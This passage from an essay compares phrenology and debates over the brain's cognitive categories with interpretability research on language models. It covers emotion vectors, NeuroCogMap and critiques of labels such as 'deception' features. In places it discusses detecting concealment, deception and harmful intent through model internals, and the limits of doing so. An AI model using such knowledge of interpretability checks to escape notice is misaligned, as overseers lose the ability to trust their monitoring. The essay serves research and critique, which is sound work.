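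She also suggests comparing directions. According to Peiris, the system card gives a cosine similarity of about 0.13 between a feature for unsafe and risky code and its nearest emotion vectors, which are for intense negative emotions. This similarity is weak, but higher than one would expect between two random directions in a large model. No such figure exists for the concealment features, and calculating one would not require rerunning any episodes.

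Anthropic used both methods together in another part of the same system card, where Mythos Preview answered 450 questions about its own circumstances. Emotion vectors correlated only moderately (0.18 to 0.46) with a language model's ratings of the emotion expressed in the answers. In some answers the vectors showed negative emotion that the ratings did not. Dictionary features related to hiding emotions were active in some of these answers, but in the published example they were active where the model was writing about "performing contentment", and Anthropic thought they might reflect only the literal text.

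No one seems to have published a direct reply to Peiris or the results of the test. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, still includes emotion probes in its chapter on model welfare, while its main analysis of the model's internals is in the chapter on alignment. *When Emotion Descriptors Fail*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the related suggestion that some emotion vectors help a model manage conflicting constraints and need names of their own.

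The most relevant new evidence may come from a study by Han and colleagues, which Hollowell describes. They derived a direction from the rewards a model received in a reinforcement-learning task, without using emotion words, that matched the valence axis of the emotion vectors very closely (R² = 0.948). The axis is therefore unlikely to be just a by-product of the word list. But a direction that distinguishes reward from its absence could as easily be called "going well" as "happy".

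## Attempts to revise the list of mental categories

When researchers fail to find a place in the brain for "disgust" or "working memory", they may have scanned too few people or chosen the wrong tasks, or the categories themselves may be wrong. Most of these categories come from ordinary speech or from psychologists who tried to explain behaviour long before brain scanning existed. Since about 2005, some neuroscientists and philosophers have argued for revising the list of mental processes, known as the cognitive ontology.

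Poldrack and Yarkoni (2016), in *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies*, point out that an eighteenth-century psychologist could have answered the question "What are the parts of the mind?" with a list of faculties, whereas hardly any psychologist today has an answer. (They add that the phrenologists adopted the old list, though Gall in fact replaced it with his own.)

### Regions that take part in many tasks

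A part of the left fusiform gyrus that some researchers have linked to reading is also active when people name pictures or tell Braille patterns apart by touch. In 2005 Cathy Price and Karl Friston suggested looking for a more abstract function that all these tasks share, such as "sensorimotor integration", which means linking what people perceive to what they do or say.

The philosopher Colin Klein objected in 2012 that such abstract descriptions are unlikely to tell psychologists much. Almost every task in a brain scanner links a perception to a response, so "sensorimotor integration" rules out very little.

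An abstract label is more useful if it also predicts which tasks will activate the region less. The front part of the insula, for example, is active in studies of subjects as different as empathy and speech sounds. Poldrack and Yarkoni describe an analysis by Chang and colleagues, who used the Neurosynth database to find which topics become more probable when this area is active. Switching between tasks and holding back a response ranked highest. Poldrack and Yarkoni suggest that the area performs a basic function that all complex, goal-directed tasks need, which would explain why it is active in so many different studies.

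Klein preferred to describe a region's function differently in each context. If someone is reading, activity in the fusiform region may be good evidence that they are recognising letters, but if they are naming a picture, it is not. Poldrack and Yarkoni agree that such limited claims may be feasible. Limiting a claim to one context makes reverse inference safer because fewer other explanations remain. But researchers can answer any awkward result by declaring a new context, so they need to define the contexts before they look at the data.

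The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson explains the overlap between tasks by *reuse*, in which evolution and learning put existing circuits to new uses. Each region therefore takes part in many tasks, and tasks differ mainly in which regions they combine. In one of Anderson's examples, part of the left parietal lobe helps people tell which of their fingers someone has touched, and disrupting it with magnetic pulses also makes them worse at comparing numbers. Anderson and Marcie Penner-Wilger proposed that people represent numbers partly with a circuit that originally kept track of fingers. If so, "finger area" and "number area" are both poor names for it, because each describes only part of what it does.

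In *After Phrenology* (2014), Anderson recommended describing a brain region by a profile of how often it is active in different kinds of task. A profile avoids the mistake of choosing one name, but its headings are still words like "attention", "emotion" and "language", so it will divide the mind badly if those words do.

### The Cognitive Atlas

Before researchers can test a mental category, they have to agree on what it means. Poldrack and Yarkoni collected four published definitions of working memory. One requires manipulating information as well as keeping it in mind, another requires only keeping a limited amount of it active, and a third describes a hypothetical system that gives other processes access to information. A map of "working memory" that pools studies using these definitions may show several different things.

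Researchers also tend to name a task after the process they hope it measures. Poldrack and Yarkoni found more than 1,800 papers with the phrase "working memory task" in the title or abstract. In 99 abstracts the task was the "N-back", in which people watch a series of items and say whether each one matches the item a certain number of steps earlier. Other researchers had seriously questioned whether the N-back measures working memory at all.

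Their remedy is the Cognitive Atlas, an online catalogue modelled on the Gene Ontology, in which biologists record the parts and processes of cells and how they are related. The Atlas lists mental concepts separately from tasks. Contributors can record that one concept is a kind or part of another, and that a particular comparison within a task measures a concept. For example, a popular theory holds that working memory includes a store for sounds. People find lists of similar-sounding words harder to remember than lists of different-sounding ones, so the catalogue would link the sound store to the comparison between these lists, not to the whole memory task.

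Such a catalogue could reveal that two researchers disagree only about a word. If each listed the tasks that measure working memory, they might find that they agree about every task and that one of them applies the term more broadly. The catalogue could also help with real disagreements. Some psychologists think that people stop an action by actively inhibiting it, and others think that a competing action wins. The two theories predict different patterns of similarity across many tasks, both in behaviour and brain activity, so researchers could test them against a large, well-labelled collection of data. In 2016 Poldrack and Yarkoni presented both uses as future possibilities.

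A catalogue makes it easier to test concepts but does not determine which ones are real. Someone could have entered Gall's 27 faculties in the same format, along with the skulls that were supposed to measure them. Biologists can isolate a protein, but Poldrack and Yarkoni note that major psychological concepts go in and out of fashion, usually without an experiment refuting them.

### Categories derived from 25 years of scans

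Another approach is to use brain scans to determine which mental terms belong together. Beam, Potts and colleagues did this on the largest scale in *A data-driven framework for mapping domains of human neurobiology* (2021). They collected 18,155 articles from 25 years of brain scanning and assigned the 605,292 locations of reported activity to 118 brain structures. They also searched the full texts for 1,683 mental terms from the Cognitive Atlas and similar lists. They used 70% of the articles to build their categories, 20% to adjust them and 10% for a final test.

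For each term and structure, they compared the number of articles containing both with the number to expect by chance:

PMI = log [ P(term and structure) / (P(term) × P(structure)) ]

PMI stands for *pointwise mutual information*. Suppose that of 10,000 articles, 100 mention a "face identification task" and 500 report activity in the left amygdala. If the two were unrelated, about 5 articles would have both. If 20 do, the PMI is log 4. A more common term that occurred with the amygdala four times as often as expected would have the same PMI.

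Each structure now had a profile of 1,683 numbers, one per term. A clustering program grouped structures with similar profiles into circuits. PMI can be high for very rare terms, so Beam and colleagues used a measure that favours common terms to pick up to 25 for each circuit. They then shortened each list to the length at which terms and activity best predicted each other. A circuit and its terms make up a *domain*, named after the term most closely connected with the others.

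With six circuits, the domains were memory, reward, cognition, manipulation, vision and language. Four of them cut across familiar distinctions:

| Domain | Main brain areas | How it differs from familiar categories |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Amygdala and hippocampus | Includes fear and other emotions |
| Reward | Middle of the frontal lobes, nucleus accumbens | Separates reward from other emotions |
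| Cognition | Middle of the frontal lobes | Combines self-control, salience and emotion |
| Manipulation | Frontal and parietal lobes | Combines perceiving something with responding to it |

Beam and colleagues consider the absence of an emotion domain consistent with Barrett's view that the brain constructs emotions from more general processes. But that absence depends on how many circuits the researchers asked the clustering program to produce. They chose six, partly because that version was the easiest to interpret. With eight circuits, the memory domain split in two, and one half was an emotion domain centred on the amygdala. With 22, memory split further into domains such as recall and encoding. The researchers say that no number is optimal, and all three versions did well on their measures. The study therefore can't settle whether emotion is a basic category. The language domain, by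 contrast, hardly changed with the number of circuits.

The names are even less stable. In an earlier draft of the study, what appears to be the "cognition" domain was called "reaction time".

### Comparison with expert categories

Beam and colleagues compared their six domains with two lists made by experts. The first was the Research Domain Criteria (RDoC), a framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health, intended as a more biological basis for studying mental illness. Its six domains include "negative valence" and "social processes". The second was the DSM, the manual psychiatrists use for diagnosis, which the researchers divided into nine groups of disorders.

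In the first comparison, a program predicted the terms in an article from the locations of brain activity, and the locations from the terms. The new domains scored slightly higher than both expert lists in both directions. For predicting locations from terms, they scored 0.02 to 0.05 higher than RDoC and about 0.06 to 0.09 higher than the DSM, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

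Beam and colleagues also assigned every article to its closest domain and checked whether articles in the same domain resembled one another more than they resembled the rest. The new domains again did better than RDoC. The DSM also did better than RDoC, which surprised the researchers because RDoC was supposed to follow the brain more closely. The new domains and RDoC both did better than the DSM on the last measure, which was how well a domain's overall pattern matched single articles.

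The comparison somewhat favored the new domains. Beam and colleagues built them from links between terms and brain activity, and adjusted them to better predict activity from terms and terms from activity. They chose the terms for RDoC and the DSM by similarity of meaning, without tuning them for prediction. They ran the final test on articles they had not used to build or adjust the domains, so the advantage is not simply a result of overfitting. But a list tuned for prediction ought to predict better than one that experts wrote for other purposes. It would be more impressive if the new domains also did better at something they were not tuned for, such as predicting which patients respond to a treatment.

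### Old words in the new categories

The new categories depend on the vocabulary of the old ones. The clustering could group "fear" with "memory", but it could not produce a concept that none of the 1,683 terms named. Some of these terms came from RDoC itself. Counting words across a whole article also blurs the distinctions between terms, because a paper on memory that discusses fear in its introduction counts as mentioning both.

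To check how much the scans had contributed, Beam and colleagues repeated the clustering with terms alone and added the brain structures afterwards. This version had domains for emotion and inference, but none for reward or manipulation, and was closer to both RDoC and the DSM. Using the locations of activity had therefore made the categories less similar to the experts' lists.

That is a good answer to the charge that the method merely sorts words, but the locations are not independent of the words. Researchers who study fear often look specifically at the amygdala, so they are more likely to report activity there than researchers who study arithmetic. Beam and colleagues acknowledge that such habits affect both kinds of data, though they think defining terms and circuits together reduces the problem. The method also assigns each structure to only one circuit, which is hard to reconcile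 with the fact that regions like the insula are active in many tasks. Beam told the Chen Institute that the six categories should be taken "as a hypothesis".

Researchers can reduce their dependence on words by starting from whole maps of brain activity. Quah, Jo and colleagues did this in *A data-driven latent variable approach to validating the research domain criteria framework*, using 84 maps from 19 studies with 6,192 participants. Their statistical model allows for a general component that all tasks share, in addition to more specific ones. Almost any task requires people to pay attention and follow instructions, and without a general component, the resulting shared activity could be mistaken for a link between two particular categories. But people designed the tasks to study memory, reward and other established concepts, and methods like this can only find divisions that the tasks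 bring out.

### Concepts that explain behaviour

All these proposals assume that good mental categories should correspond to something in the brain, which many psychologists and philosophers dispute. Petersen and Fiez wrote in 1993 that nobody should expect to find a "tennis forehand area", although some people clearly have a better forehand than others. A forehand combines many simpler operations, and the same may be true of working memory.

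Fodor made a more general argument in 1974, using money as an example. Coins, banknotes and entries in a bank's records have no interesting physical property in common, but economists can still state laws about money. Psychologists might likewise have good laws about memory even if it depends on different parts of the brain in different people. Similar-sounding words are hard to remember, which is evidence that people store them partly by sound, whether or not a scanner can show where they are stored.

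Poldrack and Yarkoni accept part of this argument. They think it very unlikely that any region or network corresponds neatly to working memory, but they don't conclude that psychologists should drop the term, because the only biologically accurate replacement might be a long list of separate mechanisms, too unwieldy to be useful. They know of no general rule for telling a concept that is no longer useful from one that only lacks a counterpart in the brain.

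Still, Poldrack and Yarkoni would give some weight to evidence about the brain. Suppose a model with one adjustable number explains 92% of the variation in some behaviour, and a model with eight explains 93%. Researchers would normally prefer the first, because the seven extra numbers add only one percentage point. But if each of the eight corresponds to a well-understood biological quantity, and the single number corresponds to nothing in particular, Poldrack and Yarkoni would choose the second.

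How much brain evidence matters depends on what a mental category is supposed to explain. If "working memory" means only that people can keep a phone number in mind while they look for a pen, no scan could show that it doesn't exist. If it means a single mechanism that does this in every task, then finding several unrelated mechanisms would be strong evidence against it. The old names for mental faculties were ambiguous in the same way.

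### NeuroCogMap

In July 2026, Sun, Lu and colleagues applied much of this programme to language models in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. They extracted researchers' terms for models' abilities from 5,683 conference papers about language models. They merged terms with similar meanings into 45 "capabilities", including causal reasoning, verification, ethical reasoning and safety, and linked each one to the datasets that the papers had used to test it.

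They then ran Gemma 2 2B on these datasets and recorded the activity of about 426,000 dictionary features across all 26 layers. They discarded features that were active in no more than 3% of the sentences, then the less selective half of the rest. A feature for something that comes up in only one sentence in fifty therefore could not appear in the map, however important. A clustering program sorted the remaining features into 270 *parcels* by how similarly they responded to the sentences. Unlike a brain parcel, which is a patch of tissue, one of these parcels can include features from many layers.

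Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, named each parcel after examining its keywords and up to 50 of its strongest examples. The names include "Celebrity Knowledge Retrieval", "Contradiction Analysis" and "Legal-Moral Evaluation". Sun and colleagues had tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 parcels, and 270 received the highest score. Since 60% of the score came from judgements of how good and how distinct the descriptions were, the choice of 270 depends partly on how easily a language model could describe the parcels.

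To link parcels to capabilities, Sun and colleagues computed

M = ½ z(R) + ½ z(Q)

where R combines a parcel's activity on the capability's datasets with the effect of steering it, Q is the similarity between the written descriptions of the parcel and the capability, and z puts the two on the same scale. Half of every link therefore comes from a comparison of wording. Finally, they arranged the capabilities in four levels (perception, representation, abstraction and application), partly inspired by Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme from education.

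The paper reports a large number of tests, and they differ in how easily they could have gone against the map:

| Claim | Result | Could the test have failed? |
|---|---|---|
| The text that activates a parcel has a common theme | Average similarity was 0.64 within parcels and 0.43 between them | Yes, but features grouped for responding to the same sentences should do well |
| A parcel's description predicts its activity | Descriptions did better than random groupings or keywords alone on 40 held-out datasets | Yes |
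| Matched parcels in different models have similar activity | They were more alike than randomly paired parcels | Yes |
| Matched parcels in different models have similar meanings | They were more alike than randomly paired parcels | Hardly, because the researchers matched them by their descriptions |
| Parcels contribute to the capabilities linked to them | Suppressing linked parcels made correct answers less probable than suppressing unrelated ones | Yes, but the effect of steering had helped to select the links |
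| The model's abilities divide into these 45 capabilities | None | No |

The suppression test has another problem. To suppress a parcel, the researchers subtracted the highest strength they had observed for each of its features, even where a feature was inactive. This is a much larger disturbance than removing only the feature's actual activity. If the linked parcels contained more features or stronger ones than the unrelated parcels, suppressing them could do more damage for that reason alone.

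Sun and colleagues fixed the 45 capabilities before they grouped any features, and they describe no step for removing, merging or splitting capabilities based on the activity. If "verification" and "judgment" had depended on the same parcels, both would have stayed on the list. Like a rule that picks the top 1% of units, the formula will produce a list of parcels for any capability, even one made up from a handful of random datasets. Beam and colleagues also took their words from the literature, but their procedure could group them differently from the experts' categories, and it combined emotion with memory.

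Sun and colleagues tested the order of the four levels more fairly, with an experiment that could have contradicted it. They trained small models from scratch on facts about invented people. Some models also practised looking up or recalling single facts, and these became better at questions that combine two facts than models that spent the same amount of extra training on the combined questions. This result supports the idea that reasoning builds on retrieval, but it is not evidence about most of the 45 capabilities.

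The map also helped to detect and correct errors. In one test on harmful requests, steering a few parcels raised Gemma 2 2B's rate of correct refusals from 38.3% to 98.6%. The effect is large, although a model that refused everything would score 100%. The method picks the parcels whose activity differs most between good and bad answers, so their names played no part in the choice. The activity of the 270 parcels also predicted brain responses in people listening to stories slightly better than the model's ordinary activations did (correlations of 0.41 and 0.37), but this prediction did not use the 45 capabilities either.

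The names matter more when Sun and colleagues explain why the model makes factual errors. A parcel called "Country Identification" was more active in false answers to questions designed to invite common misconceptions, but more active in true answers to plain factual questions. They conclude that errors on the misconception questions come from retrieving facts without checking them, and errors on the plain questions from failing to coordinate the retrieval. They may be right, but the parcel's name would have fitted either result. The two sets of questions may also just differ in how often a correct answer mentions a country.

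Sun and colleagues describe the capabilities as "task-grounded, distributed functional constructs" and deny that they are direct counterparts of human faculties. For example, a task that requires memory in a person may only require a language model to look back at earlier text. Their use of "memory" is close to naming an ability without claiming that a single mechanism produces it. But they also say that parcels map "selectively and causally" onto capabilities, which makes the list sound more like a discovery about the model.

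A null control could sort the same datasets at random into 45 fake capabilities and test whether the real ones have more selective parcels. A more demanding test would group the datasets by the parcels they activate, without using the capability names, and count how many of the 45 real capabilities reappear.

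## What interpretability critics take from this history

The main published critiques of interpretability draw on modern neuroscience, not phrenology. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, for example, starts from statistical mistakes in brain scanning, and Hu and colleagues start from face cells and songbirds. But one objection, about how much a name can explain, does come directly from phrenology.

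### An organ for the love of children

Spurzheim called the love of offspring "philoprogenitiveness". In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James imagined asking why he liked children and hearing that he had a large organ of philoprogenitiveness. James complained that this answer only renames what it is supposed to explain, and leaves out what liking children consists of and how a piece of brain could produce it. He described the phrenologists' faculties as "fully equipped persons in a particular mental attitude". Their faculty of language, for instance, would need ideas, a memory for words, a way of connecting the two, and control of the mouth, so its organ would have to be almost a whole brain in miniature.

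James allowed that phrenologists might be good at reading character. He wrote that a firm jaw may be a sign of a strong will, but nobody thinks the jaw is the organ of the will. Bulging eyes might also go with a gift for language even if the brain behind them had no special role in language. His objection would therefore hold even if all of Gall's matching examples had been correct.

The German philosopher Johann Friedrich Herbart had attacked the older, general faculties in the early nineteenth century. People group many acts of remembering under the word "memory", he argued, and then mistake the name of the group for a force that causes the acts. He thought this turned psychology into mythology. In his own theory there were no faculties, only ideas that push one another out of consciousness, and he wrote equations for it. If two completely opposed ideas have strengths a and b, and a is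 the larger, then

loss of a = b² / (a + b)  loss of b = ab / (a + b)

In Herbart's theory, ideas with strengths of 3 and 1 would lose 0.25 and 0.75, leaving 2.75 and 0.25. An idea that others have suppressed recovers when they weaken, so Herbart could describe remembering without a faculty of memory. Nobody found a way to measure the strengths, and psychologists dropped the theory. But it was the kind of explanation James wanted, because it proposed steps that would produce remembering.

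The computer scientist Drew McDermott brought the complaint to AI in 1976, in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers were giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understands. He thought the General Problem Solver, a program from the 1950s, would have caused less needless excitement if its name had described how it searched for solutions.

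McDermott's programmers chose names before their program had done anything, whereas a feature label usually rests on some observed activity. But his test works on features too. "The model gave a false answer because its deception feature was active" sounds like an explanation. Replacing the label with a number and a description of the evidence gives "The model gave a false answer because feature 20,415, which is usually active on text about lying, was active". This version makes it obvious that nobody has said what the feature does to the answer.

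### Parts without mechanisms

If removing feature 20,415 makes a model give fewer false answers, researchers have found a cause but not yet a mechanism, according to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024). A mechanism consists of parts, their activities, and the organisation in space and time through which they give rise to the behaviour. Vilas and colleagues think that many interpretability studies locate a part and stop there. They repeat the philosopher Carl Craver's warning about filler terms such as "encode", "represent" and "produce", which sound like activities but don't explain how anything happens.

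Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits people need to process speech, but they understood what each part does much better once they had proposed the computational steps involved. Vilas and colleagues cite this as a precedent and recommend doing the same for language models, using Marr's levels of problem, steps and parts, plus a level for the basic operations that make up the steps.

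They work through the recall of facts. The model receives a subject and a relation, such as "France" and "capital", and has to supply the missing item. In one candidate algorithm, the model raises the score of every word associated with the subject, does the same for the relation and for the two together, adds up the scores, and picks the highest. Leaving out the joint step and using invented numbers, this might give:

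| Candidate answer | Score from "France" | Score from "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Euro | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| London | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Someone who knows only that a layer matters for recalling facts can predict that damaging it will cause mistakes, but someone who knows the algorithm can predict which mistakes. Without the scores from "capital", the model should answer "euro", and without the scores from "France", it should answer "London". If the model answers "banana" in both cases, the algorithm is probably wrong.

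Vilas and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step proposal of this kind might have prevented the surprise Hase and colleagues reported when they found that causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit a fact. This is speculation, since nobody had such a proposal to test at the time. Vilas and colleagues also ask how likely a method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. Running the method on a random network is meant to test this.

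The best reply to this criticism is circuit tracing, in which researchers follow how features affect one another from the prompt to the answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This explanation passes McDermott's test because the diagram would still predict how swapping one group of features for another changes the answer, even if every label were replaced with a number.

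Such explanations are still incomplete. The researchers traced a substitute network, in which learned features replaced part of the model's computation, and grouped the features by hand. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Vilas and colleagues accept incomplete explanations, which they call "mechanistic sketches", as long as researchers treat the gaps as work to be done.

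Interpretability critics object to the hope that researchers could explain a network by taking it apart without any prior theory. Neuroscientists had similar hopes for mapping all the connections in the brain, and one critic wrote that such projects had "overpromised and underdelivered". Even a researcher with no theory has to choose which components to study and how to disturb them.

### Neurons, features and populations

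Hu and colleagues focus on the choice of component, arguing that researchers who find an interpretable unit, whether a neuron or a feature, tend to assume that the model computes with units of that kind.

Neuroscientists once made the same assumption about single cells. In 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed "gnostic" cells, each of which would respond to one familiar thing, such as a particular face. Charles Gross and colleagues then found cells in monkeys that responded best to shapes as complex as a hand, which seemed to support the idea. But other researchers found information that no single cell carried. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues studied motor cortex cells that were active when monkeys moved an arm. Each cell responded most strongly to one direction of movement, but it also responded to many others.

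In a simplified case, one cell responds most strongly to movement to the right and another to movement upwards. If a cell's response is the cosine of the angle between the movement and its preferred direction, a movement 30° above the horizontal gives responses of about 0.87 and 0.5. A response of 0.87 from the first cell alone could mean 30° above the horizontal or 30° below it, but the two responses together determine the direction. This is a *population code*. Calling the first cell "the rightward cell" would describe the movement it responds to most strongly, but not how the brain could use its response.

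Later work also examined how brain activity changes over time. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, cells in both halves of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. Each half can apparently hold the plan and restore it to the other, so researchers who studied only one half would have missed how the plan survives.

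According to Hu and colleagues, research on image-recognition networks followed a similar path. Early studies found units that responded to particular objects. Morcos and colleagues then reported that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance for the network's task. But Bau and colleagues found that manipulating some interpretable units did change a network's output. Hu and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the choice of what to study, a single neuron or a population, as a hypothesis. Researchers who find a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population still carries the information without it, and those who find a pattern across a population should check whether a few neurons would be enough.

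The right level for describing dictionary features may be a group of features. Hu and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which separately trained autoencoders found different features that occupied much the same subspaces. Suppose one autoencoder finds the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). No direction in the first pair matches one in the second, so labels for single directions might differ completely. But both pairs span the same plane, so a statement about the plane would hold for either autoencoder.

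In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reply that there may be no single correct way to divide a network. A small dictionary might have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Interpretability researchers call this *feature splitting* and often treat it as a sign that they have not yet found the true features. Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where one scientist studies organs and another studies cells, and neither organs nor cells are the only real parts of a body. They would choose a division by how well it helps people understand, predict or change what the model does.

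Accepting two descriptions at different levels works well for organs and cells because biologists can explain how cells make up an organ. It helps less when two descriptions at the same level conflict. If one dictionary describes a snippet as a French recipe and another as a French contract, the model may well do different things in the two cases, and researchers have to find out which description its later layers act on.

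### Labels that go beyond the evidence

*Case Study*, part of an online framework called Mechanistic Validity, grades the evidence for sparse autoencoder features as a class. It uses standards from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability, and rates the evidence as weak by all five. Most features in a dictionary get the grade "Proposed", which means researchers have found and labelled them but have little evidence that the model computes with them. A few strong features come close to "Causally suggestive". The framework allows that many features may still be real.

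*Case Study* finds three main gaps in how researchers test features. They rarely check whether a different method finds the same feature, whether it reappears when they retrain the autoencoder, or whether another label would fit it as well. A feature labelled "deception" might instead respond to formal language with a lot of negation, or even to long sentences. If researchers skip these checks, a feature they attribute to the model might be a product of the autoencoder's dictionary.

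One way to measure agreement between two dictionaries is to divide the number of features they share by the number of distinct features across the two. If each has 100 features and they share 50, there are 150 distinct features and the agreement is 33%. *Case Study* reports low agreement for most features and higher agreement for the strongest ones. Analyses of brain scans have a comparable problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues in which different research groups analysed the same scans to answer the same questions and reached different results.

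The critics' most original argument compares steering with pharmacology. Demonstrations of steering often set a feature to five or ten times its typical strength, and at higher strengths the output becomes incoherent. Researchers seldom measure what else changes, such as fluency or accuracy. A drug company that tested a medicine only at five times the normal dose, and kept no record of side effects, would learn little about how patients respond to the normal dose.

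These verdicts are judgements about a typical feature, not counts of how many features pass each test, and some seem too harsh. *Case Study* lists comparisons between models as untested, although Bricken and colleagues had reported similar features in different models. Its more basic point, that activity on deceptive text is not enough to justify a label like "deception", is more convincing.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "feature". Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use it both for a direction inside the model and for the property of the world that the direction is supposed to represent. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* and the second the *content*. An autoencoder specifies the vehicle precisely but does not settle whether the content is the Golden Gate Bridge, suspension bridges in general or San Francisco landmarks. Philosophers disagree about what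 would settle it. Some point to the inputs that cause a representation, and others to what the system uses it for.

An accurate label would often be long, such as "a direction in layer 20 of one model that is most active on passages about fraud and lying, and that nobody has tested on fiction or sarcasm". Someone then shortens this to "the deception feature", and a reader who sees only the short version can't tell what was left out.

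### The defence of exploratory work

Many interpretability researchers would answer that a label is a working hypothesis and that demanding proof too early would hold back a young science. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic make a detailed case for early qualitative work, pointing out that someone had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. They think interpretability is at the stage of discovering cells, and that even the idea that models consist of features is open to debate. Experiments that test one hypothesis against another work well when researchers already know which hypotheses are plausible. A physicist in the 1800s who compared explanations of the Sun's energy, however carefully, would have left out nuclear fusion.

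They are also wary of scores. In 1973 the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four sets of points with nearly the same averages and the same correlation of about 0.82, but their plots look different. One is an ordinary scatter, one is a smooth curve, and the other two each have a single stray point. Olah and Jermyn's team once got promising scores from a new way of training dictionaries, and only discovered that the scores were misleading when they looked at the features. Features from the random networks also score well on automated tests, which is another reason to be wary.

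Olah and Jermyn propose looking for a "signal of structure" instead of statistical significance. Such a signal is a pattern so detailed that it cannot be noise or a fault of the instrument. No flaw in a lens could have produced the cells that Robert Hooke saw through a microscope in the seventeenth century, and they would have been a discovery even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first.

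Gall's evidence doesn't meet this standard, because a bump shared by a few thieves is a simple pattern that could easily arise by chance. Features from a random network are a harder case. If a feature is active on "butter" in every passage listed, the pattern is too orderly to be noise, but the order comes from the text. Olah and Jermyn acknowledge this problem and give the example of saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network's decision. These maps can look detailed merely because the image is detailed. The defence of qualitative work therefore still needs control experiments to rule out other sources of structure. Olah and Jermyn also concede that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

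A label is a working hypothesis only if researchers would give it up if the evidence went against it. *Case Study* suggests that the label "deception" should be doubted if steering with the feature does not make the model's output more deceptive, or if a retrained autoencoder has no similar feature. It finds that most papers don't state such conditions. A researcher who writes them down before running the tests can use a bold label without much risk.

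Without agreed tests, the field can also overlook better methods. A large laboratory can get attention for a new method because people already read its papers, but an unknown researcher with a better one may need a good score on a shared test before anyone looks at it.

### Doubts that models have nameable parts

The criticisms so far do not rule out a good enough label. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more pessimistic in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regard language models as complex systems, like the weather, in which huge numbers of weak interactions produce the behaviour. Meteorologists do not forecast rain by following every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model reasons through steps a person could grasp.

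Critics also doubt that such large models can be explained briefly. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might fill a kilobyte, a billion times less. They suspect that if such a short explanation were possible, engineers could have built a far smaller model in the first place. A summary might capture the main patterns but would lose the rare cases, where the risks often are.

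This is a strong argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but a weaker one against explaining one behaviour at a time. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at "Austin" is short because it leaves out nearly everything else the model can do. It may still fail in rare cases, such as an unusually worded question about Texas.

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite several disappointing results to support their case. In 2021, researchers found that the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT had a clear theme, but the theme changed when the sentences came from a different collection of text. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled one task. Those parts explained the model's performance less well when the researchers slightly changed the format of the questions. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse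 autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend *representation engineering*, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty. They call this a top-down approach and have used it to change how models behave. But the naming problem remains, because researchers who look for an "honesty" direction have chosen the word in advance, as Anthropic's researchers did with "desperate". Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic research is reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels and a pattern across many neurons can be part of a mechanism.

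Lewis Smith, who has worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, accepts that models represent many things as directions, but he doubts that everything a model represents has its own direction, and that every direction has a meaning a person can state on its own. It isn't clear, for example, whether "dog" is a simple concept or a combination of breeds. A model that handles three colours and three shapes might need only six features, but a large enough sparse autoencoder could learn nine, one for each combination, such as "red circle", and the longer list would be a worse description of the model.

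Some directions may have no meaning outside the model. A computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, which is essential to the program but corresponds to nothing in its input or output. If a language model had a similar direction, a labeller who looked at the passages that activate it would either find no theme or invent one.

Smith also borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system can know something without storing it anywhere in particular. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search found that it led to better positions. The preference comes from the whole search, and the reason for it may not be written down anywhere in the program. A model might similarly pursue a goal through many small habits, without having a "goal" feature.

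If Smith is right, researchers can still find dangerous features in a model, but they cannot prove the model safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. The same limit applies to brains. Researchers can find a region that people need for speech without a complete list of mental functions, but to conclude that the brain has no mechanism for something, they would have to know every form the mechanism could take.

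### The return to single neurons

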